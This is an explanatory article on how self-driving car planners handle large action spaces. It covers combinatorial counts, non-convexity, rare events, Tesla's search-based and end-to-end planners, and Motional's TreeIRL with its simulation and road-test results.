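# Self-driving cars and the size of the action space: how learned planners choose among possible manoeuvres, and what this means for safety

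## Steering, pedals and the number of possible plans

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does the driving, or most of it. The software has roughly three jobs. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lanes run, which shape is a cyclist and how fast the cyclist is moving. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning decides what the car will do. Engineers traditionally wrote a separate program for each job, but many newer systems train one neural network to do all three. In either design, the software has to choose one plan from all those open to the car, and choose again a fraction of a second later.

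An *action* is what the software outputs each time it makes a choice, and the *action space* is the set of all actions it could output. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that add language models to driving, describes several forms of action. One is a direct command that sets the steering angle, throttle and brake for the current instant. Another is a *trajectory*, a planned path with timing, usually written as a list of points that the car should reach at set times. In the dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a trajectory has twenty points a quarter of a second apart, so its *horizon*, or how far ahead it reaches, is five seconds.

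The *planner* is the part of the system that decides what the car will do next. A *policy* is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes what the car observes and returns an action. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. A planner may be a single policy, or may combine a policy with search and hand-written rules.

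A driver has a steering wheel and two pedals, but has no use for throttle and brake at the same time. *Graph-based Prediction and Planning Policy Network (GP3Net) for scalable self-driving* (2023) merges the pedals into one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and uses a second number for steering. So a car has only two controls at any instant, and the planning problem is large because the planner must set them repeatedly.

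### Counting the sequences

Steering and pedals are continuous controls, so they allow infinitely many possible actions. Dividing each control into steps makes the number finite and gives what *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a discrete action space. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used one in a simulator called GPUDrive. Their action space has seven evenly spaced levels of acceleration, from −4 to 4 metres per second squared, and thirteen steering wheel positions, from half a turn left to half a turn right. Any level can be combined with any position, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 possible actions.

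Suppose the car chooses once a second for ten seconds. Each of the 91 first choices can be followed by any of 91 second choices, so there are 8,281 possible sequences after two seconds and 753,571 after three. After ten there are 91^10, or about 4 × 10^19. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need more than 1,200 years to check them all. One choice a second is also too few, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres between choices. The simulated cars in GPUDrive choose ten times a second, so they make a hundred choices in ten seconds, and the number of possible sequences is 91^100, or roughly 10^196.

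The usual comparison for numbers like this is the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) counts possible games with the same formula, b^d, where b is the number of legal moves per position and d is the length of the game.

| | Options per choice (b) | Choices in a row (d) | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving for 10 s, one choice a second | 91 | 10 | 4 × 10^19 |
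| Chess | 35 | 80 | 3 × 10^123 |
| Driving for 10 s, ten choices a second | 91 | 100 | 8 × 10^195 |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 5 × 10^359 |

The number of possible plans for ten seconds of driving falls between the figures for chess and Go, and a little over 18 seconds would match a whole game of Go. The number depends heavily on how finely the grid divides the controls. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) divides the same two controls into 21 × 31 = 651 actions, which raises the total for a hundred choices to about 10^281, even though the road is no harder to drive.

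AlphaGo, the program that Silver and colleagues built, beat a professional player without searching every possible game. One network estimated who was winning, so the search could stop long before the end of the game, and another selected a few promising moves, so the search could ignore the rest. Irpan (2016), in a blog post about such comparisons, argues that the number of positions is a poor measure of difficulty. He gives the example of a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of any size. It has infinitely many positions, yet perfect play depends only on the remainder when the number of stones is divided by three. He argues that a problem is harder the less a player can learn from one position about the next. A number like 10^196 shows only that a program can't try every possibility.

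### What the count hides

Evaluating one driving plan reveals a great deal about similar plans. If a planner controls only the pedals on a straight road and chooses one of seven acceleration levels each second, there are 282,475,249 possible sequences over ten seconds. As long as the car does not come to a standstill, its final speed depends only on the sum of the ten accelerations, which can take only 61 values. Its final position also depends on their order, since braking early reduces the distance travelled more than braking late, but there are at most 601 possible final positions, about 67 centimetres apart. At ten choices a second, the redundancy is far greater. Choosing the next higher acceleration level for a tenth of a second shifts the car by less than a centimetre in that time and changes its speed by 13 centimetres per second, which the next choice can cancel.

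Many of the other sequences are impossible for a real car or intolerable for its passengers. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined a grid of the same size, 7 × 13, in another simulator. That simulator let each command differ from the last by any amount, so a car could go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, or swing its steering across the whole range. A real car has inertia, and its steering motor needs time to turn the wheels. Without such limits, the trained cars drove outside the range of even aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of their steps.

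Higher speed narrows the choice of steering angles further. In the bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats the two wheels of each axle as one, a car's sideways acceleration is v² tan δ / L, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. Doubling the speed quadruples the sideways acceleration at a given steering angle. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, let their simulated cars set the front wheels to 0, 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 or 38 degrees on either side, and penalised acceleration above 3 metres per second squared. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, that threshold allows about 19 degrees at 18 km/h, 2.5 degrees at 50 km/h and half a degree at 108 km/h. Only three of the thirteen settings stay within the threshold at 50 km/h, and only the straight-ahead setting does at 108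 km/h.

Recordings of real traffic confirm that drivers use little of the space. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022), in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, fitted smooth curves to trajectories in three large public datasets. An eight-second trajectory sampled ten times a second takes 160 numbers to write down. A sixth-degree polynomial for each of the two directions takes fourteen, and in Waymo's data it reproduced the cars' trajectories with an average error of 3.7 centimetres lengthwise and 1.6 centimetres sideways. Errors of more than a metre came from faults in the recordings. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similarly close fits. The car's present position, speed and acceleration fix six of the fourteen numbers, so a planner has about eight left to choose. Ten settings for each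 would make a hundred million candidates, which is far fewer than 10^196 but still a lot to check several times a second. The average errors describe ordinary driving, because violent swerves are too rare in such data to affect them much.

### Left or right

Obstacles make planning harder because a program can't rely on making small improvements to a single starting plan. Without obstacles, it could start with any sensible choice of the eight numbers that describe a smooth curve, then adjust them until no small change improved the plan.

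When a van has stopped in the middle of a wide one-way street with room on both sides, one good plan passes two metres to the left of the van's centre and another passes two metres to the right. A car that followed the point-by-point average of the two plans would drive straight into the van. A set is convex if it contains everything on the straight line between any two of its members, so the set of safe plans is non-convex. When Tesla's engineers presented their planner in 2021, they named non-convexity and the number of dimensions as central difficulties.

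Non-convexity causes problems for both search and learning. A search that makes small changes to a plan passing on the left will find the best plan on the left but never the one on the right. *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (2020) explains that planners of this kind typically find the best plan in each class separately and then compare them. If half the drivers in a neural network's training data went left and half went right, and training rewards the smallest average squared error, the network's best single answer is the mean, which runs into the van. Xu and colleagues show a mild case from their benchmark, in which human raters had marked one plan that kept to the lane and one that changed lanes. The network's predicted path ran between the two at high speed and received the lowest possible score.

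When the obstacle moves, timing matters too. *Spatiotemporal motion planning with combinatorial reasoning for autonomous driving* (2022) lists four options for an obstacle that crosses the car's path: go before it, go after it, or steer around it on the left or the right. Five such obstacles would give up to 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) confirms that the number grows exponentially with the number of nearby objects, but adds that many combinations are unrealistic, because there is no room on one side or the object is too far away to matter. That may leave a few dozen distinct plans. This is a small number for a computer, but it matters more than 10^196 because the car cannot switch plans halfway through, for example to pass the van on the other side once it is alongside.

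Unlike a Go player's single opponent, who places one stone at a time in full view, other road users all move at once, and what they do depends partly on what the car does. If the car has to merge ahead of three others, each of which may make room or hold its speed, a single plan has eight possible outcomes, or 64 if each driver can choose again within the planning horizon. The software also cannot finish predicting before it starts planning, because a driver who would yield to a car that edges forward may not yield to one that waits.

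### The long tail

Most miles of driving involve nothing unusual. The *long tail* is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. The name comes from the shape of a bar graph that sorts situations from most to least frequent, with a few tall bars followed by a great many tiny ones.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complain that the term "long tail" has no clear definition, and attempts to measure it have used different boundaries. Xu and colleagues automatically filtered 6.4 million miles of driving logs for situations such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control and people in uniform directing traffic. The filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of those, leaving 0.03 per cent of the total. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*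 (2026) ranks situations by frequency in an older dataset and draws the line at 80 per cent of cumulative frequency, which puts overtaking, changing lanes and driving at night in the long tail. The two boundaries differ by a factor of several hundred, so a claim that a system "handles the long tail" means little without a definition of the tail.

Liu and Feng treat rarity as a separate difficulty from the size of the space. In a very large space, data are thin everywhere. When the events that matter are rare, data can be plentiful and still contain almost nothing about them. Nearly every mile of driving passes without incident, whereas every game of Go ends with a winner and a loser. Liu and Feng calculate that if only a fraction ρ of the training samples carries any information about safety, then, under a simplifying assumption of independence, the variance of the learning signal is at least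 1/ρ times what it would be if one could count only the informative samples. With one informative sample in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger.

A rare situation does not always need a rare action. In the clips that Xu and colleagues selected for their rarity, the cars mostly went straight, though this category includes hard braking and swerving. Turns made up about 30 per cent and lane changes 10.3 per cent. A flock of birds on the road is unusual, but the car may only need to ease off the throttle. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the related point that a case can be rare, and not encountered during development, without being difficult.

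Training data can contain few or no examples of ordinary manoeuvres. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) searched nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, for manoeuvres that were rare in the training data and found no three-point turns. Moving off after a full stop, as drivers do at red lights, made up 0.28 per cent of the training samples.

Full emergency braking is the action that matters most for safety. Many drivers go years without using it, but an ordinary event, such as a car ahead stopping short, can require it. The grid of 91 actions does not include it. The hardest braking in the grid is 4 metres per second squared, which stops a car from 50 km/h in about 24 metres. At the lowest road grip that Sisask and colleagues simulated, a car could brake at nearly 7 metres per second squared and stop in 14 metres. A designer who trims the action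 space to make learning easier can therefore remove the one action that would have prevented a crash. The results of Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest that such limits can increase collisions. When they confined their policies to the range of aggressive human driving, the share of cars that collided rose from 0.48 to 1.65 per cent. Some of the evasive manoeuvres this ruled out were possible only in the simulator, but others may have been possible in a real car.

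### How planners learn and how researchers test them

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy human drivers. The network receives a recorded situation and proposes an action or a plan, and training reduces the difference between that proposal and what the driver did. Recordings are plentiful and the policy learns to drive in a human style, but it sees few examples of actions that people rarely take.

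*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. Cornelisse and colleagues gave each simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and deducted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The method can find manoeuvres that no recorded driver made, but it can also exploit errors in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip.

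An *open-loop test* scores a plan against a recording, which the plan cannot change. Such tests are easy to run but can mislead. Xu and colleagues point to studies in which a program did well on nuScenes by extending the car's past motion, without using the camera images. In a *closed-loop test*, the car's actions change what happens next, so errors add up and other cars may respond. *OpenLongTail* (2026) ran closed-loop tests of rare events on two versions of Alpamayo, an openly released driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The two versions collided in 59 and 61 per cent of runs. Results of 33, 50 and 100 per cent for individual categories suggest that each category had only a handful of scenes, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

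### Are two controls many?

A roboticist might consider the road car's action space small. The car in the video game Rocket League, which can also jump and fly, has eight control dimensions. *On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists settings for them that multiply to 15,000 combinations at each instant, against 91 for the simulated road car. A humanoid robot with twenty joints and seven settings for each would have about 8 × 10^16. The road car needs nine choices in a row to reach a similar number of possible plans, and the robot's number of plans also grows with each choice.

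Evidence also suggests that perception and prediction are harder than choosing an action. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their policy the road layout and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, so it did not have to perceive them. A network with only about 50,000 parameters, trained for a day on one graphics processor, reached its goal in 99.8 per cent of cases across 10,000 scenes it had not seen before. If choosing among 91 actions ten times a second were extremely hard, a network that small should have done much worse.

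This is a good objection, and it shows that the raw count is not what makes driving hard. But the result still falls well short of safe driving, mostly because of the last fraction of a per cent of cases. In the same test, 0.44 per cent of cars collided in scenes that last nine seconds, which is at least one collision for every 34 minutes of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues quote a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, which at 30 km/h is more than 800 hours of driving.

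Short scenes also hide the difficulty of planning further ahead. A car cannot move sideways, so even a small shift to one side requires steering one way and then back. *Nonholonomic Motion Planning as Efficient as Piano Mover's* (2023) notes that methods which explore a car's motions by sampling need a great many samples, even though its position and heading make up only three dimensions. At speed, choices also rule out later ones, since a driver who brakes two seconds late may have no safe plan left.

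A designer can shrink the action space by allowing fewer steering values, but with too few the car can't drive straight. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), cars with only five steering values swung from side to side and failed to stay in their lane. Nine or 27 values worked better, for a total of 36 or 108 actions. Sisask and colleagues had the same trouble with their simulator's default steering angles, which were all too sharp, and replaced some of them with smaller ones.

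Simplifying the controls does not remove the difficulty of interacting with other traffic. Sisask and colleagues tested their policies on standard routes in CARLA, another driving simulator, and again supplied the true state of the surrounding traffic. The car got stuck in 17 per cent of the scenarios. Sometimes it had halted in a tight bend. In other cases it had pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way, both cars had braked in time, and then neither moved to clear the road. Better sensors would not have helped, since the policy already had the other car's exact position.

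## Tree search guided by neural networks: Tesla's 2021 planner and Motional's TreeIRL

In August 2021 Tesla held AI Day, a public presentation meant to attract engineers. In the transcript, *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team, calls the action space "very non-convex" and high-dimensional. It has many dimensions because the plan has to give the car's position, speed and acceleration throughout the next 10 to 15 seconds.

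These two properties call for different methods. *Discrete search* works through a finite set of options, such as passing a stopped van on the left or on the right. It can compare very different plans, so it doesn't get stuck on one side of the van. But it has to try each plan separately, because it makes no use of the fact that similar plans have similar results. *Continuous optimisation* starts with one plan and calculates whether a small change to each number in it would make the plan better or worse. It then adjusts all the numbers together and repeats. It can easily handle a plan with a hundred numbers, but if the first plan passes the van on the worse side, it can get stuck there.

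Tesla's planner used both methods in turn. A coarse search compared manoeuvres and produced what Elluswamy called a convex corridor, such as the free space to the left of the van. An optimiser then adjusted a smooth curve inside the corridor to reduce a total penalty that included closeness to obstacles, travel time and discomfort.

Elluswamy's example was a car that had to make two lane changes before a left turn. In one candidate manoeuvre, the car changed lanes immediately but braked harshly. In another, it sped up, passed the neighbouring cars and changed lanes late, which risked missing the turn. The planner simulated thousands of such candidates and chose a compromise. It ran 2,500 searches in 1.5 milliseconds, according to *New in-depth analysis of Tesla's autonomous driving planning domain* (2021) by 42how, a Chinese outlet that covers the car industry. That leaves 0.6 microseconds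 per search, which is enough to compute a few simple formulas of motion but not to run a neural network of any substantial size.

42how also complains that Tesla never explained how the planner builds the corridor when there are several obstacles. This is a serious gap because the planner deals with non-convexity by choosing a corridor. If the search picks the wrong one, the optimiser will only smooth a bad plan.

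### Parking with 288 nodes

Elluswamy expected this method to become too slow on less orderly roads, and used a parking problem to show how neural networks could help. A car had to reach a free space in a car park, going around kerbs, cones and parked cars.

The first attempt used A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm from 1968. A* treats the problem as a network of *nodes*, each of which is a possible state of the car, such as a position and a heading. For every node n that it reaches, it adds two numbers:

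f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting to the node, for example the distance driven so far, and h(n), the *heuristic*, is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* always continues from the node with the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects has the lowest possible cost.

Tesla's first heuristic was the straight-line distance to the parking space. It never overestimates the driving distance, but it ignores obstacles. Suppose the space is 10 metres away behind a row of parked cars, and the shortest way around is 40 metres. A* then has to examine every reachable node whose distance driven plus straight-line distance is less than 40 metres, including the dead ends in front of the parked cars. In Tesla's demonstration, the search used 400,000 nodes. Adding a navigation route to the heuristic cut this to 22,000, but the search still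 reached each cone before backing out and trying another way.

An ideal heuristic would give the true remaining cost from every node, and the search would then go almost directly to the goal. A function that gives the expected future cost or reward from each state is called a *value function*. Tesla trained a neural network to approximate one for the parking problem and combined it with *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind AlphaGo. This search builds a tree with the car's present state at the root and possible actions as branches, and it repeats four steps:

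1. Follow the tree downwards, favouring branches that have given good results or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new node where the known part of the tree ends.
3. Estimate the outcome from that node, either with a value function or by simulating the rest with a simple policy.
4. Use the result to update the averages of all the nodes above it.

With the network's estimates, the search reached the parking space after 288 nodes. With straight-line distance, it needed about 1,400 times as many. The car park was the same each time, so a good estimate of what lies ahead can matter far more than the number of possible plans.

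Searching fewer nodes doesn't necessarily save time, because running a neural network can take thousands of times longer than working out a straight-line distance. Elluswamy gave no timings for the comparison. The demonstration also changed the search algorithm and the heuristic together, so the whole saving can't be attributed to the network. A learned value function may overestimate the remaining cost, in which case the search isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route. Most importantly for driving, nothing else in the car park moved, so the planner didn't have to predict what anyone would do. Exploring a wrong turn wasted only computing time.

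### Twenty road users in 50 milliseconds

In the 2021 presentation, Elluswamy explained that Tesla handled moving traffic by running its planner for every relevant road user as well as for the car itself. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, the planner produced two possible futures for an oncoming car, one in which it gave way and one in which it kept coming. The oncoming car was fast, so the Tesla began to pull over. When the other driver gave way after all, the Tesla changed its plan and drove on. Elluswamy said that without this kind of reasoning, the system would be "too timid" to be practical.

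Tesla presented a revised planner a year later. 42how's *2022 AI Day* (2022) describes Tesla's example, a left turn at a junction where a pedestrian was walking a dog across the road and another car was approaching from the right. The car could turn ahead of the pedestrian, turn just behind the pedestrian and force the other car to brake, or wait for both, and it waited. A turn like this can involve more than 20 road users and over 100 combinations of their paths and the car's own. Tesla allowed 50 milliseconds for the decision.

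Numerical optimisation took 1 to 5 milliseconds per candidate path, so 50 milliseconds would be enough for 10 to 50 candidates. Tesla therefore added a small neural network that proposed a path in 0.1 milliseconds, which would allow 500 in the same time. The network learned from the paths of human drivers in Tesla's fleet and from solutions that a slower program had calculated in advance without a time limit. Here the network was the fast component, the reverse of the problem in the parking example.

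*Tesla autopilot planning* (2023), an engineer's notes on the presentations, describes a tree that branches where the car's path meets someone else's, for instance into passing before or after a pedestrian. The planner scored the state at each branch and dropped the bad ones, so it did not have to work out every combination in full. The scores covered collisions, comfort, a network's estimate of whether a human driver would intervene, and how closely the manoeuvre resembled human driving.

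The intervention score lets a planner learn from mistakes that no one wrote a rule for. But drivers don't notice every danger, and they sometimes intervene only because they are impatient, so the score will miss some dangers and penalise some harmless behaviour.

Tesla also seems to have changed how it predicted other drivers. CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo* reproduces a thread by a software engineer who noticed that the 2022 planner used learned predictions of several possible futures, whereas the 2021 version predicted other cars' behaviour by running Tesla's own planner on them. The older method assumes that other people drive roughly as Tesla's software would. Learned predictions can include drivers who behave differently, such as those who run red lights, if the training data contain enough examples.

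This account of Tesla's planner comes entirely from presentations and from people who watched them. Lan and Hao (2024), in *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, found no official research publication from Tesla on its planning, and neither presentation covered how often the planner chose badly. Tesla later replaced much of this design with a single network trained to drive from camera images.

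### How TreeIRL chooses a plan

The robotaxi company Motional has published much more about a planner of this type. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network trained on human driving, and was tested on public roads in Las Vegas. Tree search normally returns only the best next action, but TreeIRL uses it to produce a hundred complete trajectories, and the network picks one.

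TreeIRL's action space is tiny. It plans only the car's speed along the centre of its lane and leaves steering to other software. For each half second of an eight-second plan, it chooses one of five values of *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, from −2 to 2 metres per second cubed. These 16 choices allow 5^16, or about 150 billion, possible plans, and the search runs for 400 rounds.

In each round, the program moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest value of

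Q + P × √((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where Q is the average result of the action so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried all the actions at that point, and P is the action's initial weight. (The full formula also has two scaling constants, both set to 1, and a tiny random number to break ties.) Motional gave all five actions the same weight, 0.2. Suppose the search has made 20 attempts from a node, 12 of them with gentle braking, for an average result of −0.5, and one with stronger braking, for a result of −0.6. The formula gives −0.25 for gentle braking and 0.05 for stronger braking, so the search tries stronger braking next, even though its only result so far was worse.

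The program estimates the outcome from a new node by simulating the remaining seconds with the *intelligent driver model*, a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front. It adds up penalties for jerk, acceleration, deviation from the speed limit, collisions, coming within two metres of an obstacle and stopping too far back. A separate network has already predicted where the other road users will be, and the program assumes that the most likely prediction is correct.

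After 400 rounds, the program collects up to a hundred end points of the tree, taking the most visited branches first, and extends each to eight seconds with the same formula. The candidates therefore tend to be variations on one response, such as slowing down for a car moving into the lane. The last network selects which variation to follow.

Motional trained that network on 1,360 hours of expert human driving, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, so engineers don't have to write down what makes driving feel natural. For each recorded situation, training marks the candidate closest to what the driver did, leaving out any that would have hit another road user. The network gives every candidate i a score z_i, and training raises the probability of choosing the marked candidate, exp(z*) / Σ exp(z_i), where z* is that candidate's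 score. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

No neural network guides the search itself in the version that Motional put on the road. The researchers had trained one by reinforcement learning but left it out, in large part because of its running time. The planner had to finish within 100 milliseconds. On a laptop processor, 400 rounds took 912 milliseconds when the network chose the actions in every simulated future, compared with 10 milliseconds using equal weights and the intelligent driver model. Using the network only to estimate values took 49 milliseconds, which was within the limit, but it made the car too cautious. The network had learned from the car's own motion and that of the vehicle in front, so it could not anticipate someone moving in from the next lane, whereas the search could because it used the predictions.

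### Simulation and Las Vegas

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with six other planners. Three were the intelligent driver model on its own, a network that imitates human drivers, and Motional's version of Gigaflow, a planner trained by self-play. The other three share parts with TreeIRL. One is the same tree search without the final network. Another is DriveIRL, Motional's earlier planner, which has the network but takes its candidates from a simple generator that aims for preset points along the lane. The third, DriveIRL-Safe, is DriveIRL with a filter that removes candidates likely to cause a collision.

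The first test used 7,051 short scenarios from Las Vegas in a simulator called nuPlan, which replays the other road users' recorded movements exactly. The imitation network caused collisions in 5 per cent of scenarios and the intelligent driver model in 2 per cent. The other planners all caused collisions in 1 per cent, so most of the scenarios were too easy to separate them. The researchers then selected 134 scenarios in which another vehicle cut in sharply at close range, and also tested the four related planners on the road.

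| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 134 difficult cut-ins | 31% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Miles on public roads | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Takeovers by the safety driver because of unsafe driving | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of driving too slowly | none in 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |

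DriveIRL-Safe and TreeIRL differ by about four collisions on the cut-ins, too few to rank them. They differ more clearly in comfort. DriveIRL-Safe stayed within normal limits of acceleration and jerk in 75 per cent of these scenarios, and TreeIRL did so in 87 per cent.

On the road TreeIRL did best by a wide margin. Tomov and colleagues write that it was close to two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL, but this holds only for takeovers related to following the vehicle ahead. DriveIRL needed 25 of these in 64 miles and TreeIRL none in 268, though TreeIRL's true rate could still be as high as one in about 90 miles, by the usual 95 per cent standard. For takeovers of all kinds, TreeIRL's rate was about a twelfth of DriveIRL's. Four of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers concerned traffic lights, and the other 11 belong to none of the three categories in the published results.

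Drivers take over when they feel that something is unsafe, and when Motional simulated the takeovers afterwards, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. This may explain part of the gap between the road and simulator results. In a more detailed simulator, with 717 scenarios chosen for their difficulty, front collisions occurred in 3 per cent of runs with TreeIRL and 5 per cent with DriveIRL, a much smaller difference than twelvefold. TreeIRL also spent the most time above the speed limit in these runs, about five seconds out of every 30.

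### Costs, predictions and missing plans

A planner that uses search is easier to check than a network that returns a single trajectory, because engineers can replay a bad decision and list the candidates with their scores. They can then tell whether the planner made a wrong prediction, gave too little weight to the danger, or had no good candidate to choose from.

Engineers can also inspect TreeIRL's cost function, which penalises collisions but does not forbid them. The collision penalty for each half-second step is 10 times the square of the difference in speed, in metres per second. Hitting the car in front at 10 metres per second adds 1,000, which no gain in comfort could outweigh. A touch at 1 metre per second adds 10, while half a second of full braking adds 9.8. A separate penalty for getting too close raises the total for the touch, but an engineer can see the trade-off and change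 the weights.

The final choice in TreeIRL is harder to inspect because the network ranks the hundred candidates by how closely they resemble human driving. The software that follows makes only minor corrections, so safety at that stage depends on the search having left no dangerous candidate in the set.

TreeIRL also depends on its predictions of what other vehicles will do. If the prediction network gives a 70 per cent chance that the car alongside will stay in its lane and a 30 per cent chance that it will cut in, TreeIRL plans as though it will certainly stay. Every candidate can then have a low collision cost and still be dangerous. Tomov and colleagues suggest averaging over several predictions, which would require more computation during the search.

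The predicted cars also do not react to what TreeIRL does. Lan and Hao point out that most planners share this assumption. Researchers have tried to remove it by building two trees. In *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023), one tree contains the car's possible trajectories and the other contains the ways the scene might develop. The planner can then prepare a different response to each development, for example slowing a little now and merging only if the other driver leaves room. *DTPP* (2023) predicts how other road users will respond to each of the car's options. To save time, it analyses the surroundings once, repeats only the last part of the prediction at each stage of the tree, and drops unpromising branches early. Such a planner can account for the possibility that edging forward will persuade another driver to yield. However, if the response it has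 learned is wrong, the car may edge forward in front of a driver who does not yield.

Slow computation can also make the car brake harshly. Motional first tried its tree search with a slower program for turning each plan into a path the car could follow. While that program was working, the search ran several more times, each time planning as if the car had already carried out the previous braking command. The planned braking quickly built up to the maximum and then reached the brakes all at once. The car braked harshly about every 5 miles with this program and about every 9 miles with a faster one.

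Finally, a search can only choose from the plans it generates. Most of DriveIRL's preset candidates were unsuitable in any given situation, and sometimes all of them were. When the safety filter removed the dangerous ones, the remaining candidates were often abrupt or slow, as the road results for DriveIRL-Safe show. TreeIRL adapts its candidates to the situation, but its five jerk values still limit which plans it can generate. Starting from a steady speed, a plan in the tree takes three and a half seconds to reach full braking, so the tree can't contain an immediate emergency stop. The formula that extends the plans can brake harder, but only after the tree ends.

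TreeIRL can't swerve. Giving it five steering options at each step would raise the number of possible plans from 150 billion to about 2 × 10^22, and Tomov and colleagues expect that the search would need far too many rounds with TreeIRL's simple guidance. They propose guiding the search with a stronger learned policy, which would have to run many times faster than the one they left out of TreeIRL.

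## Copying human drivers: Tesla's end-to-end network

A planner that imitates human drivers doesn't need to search through possible manoeuvres. The drivers in the recordings already chose among them, and the network only has to reproduce their choices. On the road, the trained network turns the latest sensor data into a steering angle and an acceleration in one pass. Adding steering to such a network takes only one more output, whereas adding it to TreeIRL's search would make the search far too large.

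In an *end-to-end system*, engineers train one network, or a chain of networks together, to turn sensor data into a driving plan, with no hand-written planner in between.

### From ALVINN to Full Self-Driving

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University connected a small neural network to the steering of a converted van. The network, described in *ALVINN*, received a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels and a coarse laser scan. It had 45 steering outputs, each representing a different curve between sharp left and sharp right, and the van followed the curve whose output had the highest value. In training, the correct curve had a target value of 1.00, its neighbours 0.89, and so on down to 0.10 four places away, so a near miss counted as partly right. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

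This first version learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a later version learned from a human driver's example in less than five minutes. The original network had trouble at forks in the road, where it could give high values to both branches, making the steering swing back and forth between them.

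NVIDIA revived the approach with DAVE-2, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). DAVE-2 replaced the 45 outputs with one continuous number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so the value is zero on a straight road. The network learned from about 72 hours of driving, using only the parts in which the driver stayed in one lane. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the researchers assumed in their simulator, a human had to step in about every five minutes.

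Tesla's Full Self-Driving software used a hand-written planner until 2024. Version 12 then replaced thousands of lines of C++ code with a single network trained on recordings from customers' cars, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Version 13 took in sharper video at about 36 frames a second. Version 14 made the model much larger and added microphones, which can pick up sirens.

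### Two billion tokens in, two out

Ashok Elluswamy, who had presented the 2021 search planner and now leads Tesla's AI team, explained the new design at a computer vision conference in October 2025. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said that the network must turn about two billion input tokens into two output tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. A *token* is one of the pieces into which engineers cut data before a network processes it. In this calculation, a token of video is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels:

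- 7 cameras × 36 frames per second × 30 seconds = 7,560 images
- 7,560 images × 5 million pixels = 37.8 billion pixels
- 37.8 billion pixels ÷ 25 pixels per patch = about 1.5 billion tokens

Eight cameras would give 1.7 billion. Thirty seconds of sound at 48,000 samples a second adds only 1.4 million samples, so "two billion" is a generous rounding.

Elluswamy calls this the *curse of dimensionality*: the number of examples needed to cover a space grows very rapidly as its dimensions increase. In 2021 he had described the plan as the high-dimensional part of the problem. Tesla's perception software then gave the planner a compact description of the scene, and the planner had to work out 10 to 15 seconds of motion. The new network receives raw video and returns only the next action. Ten seconds of driving still contain 360 actions, at 36 a second, but in Elluswamy's description the network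 never compares whole sequences of them. The difficulty now is working out which of the two billion tokens explain what the driver did.

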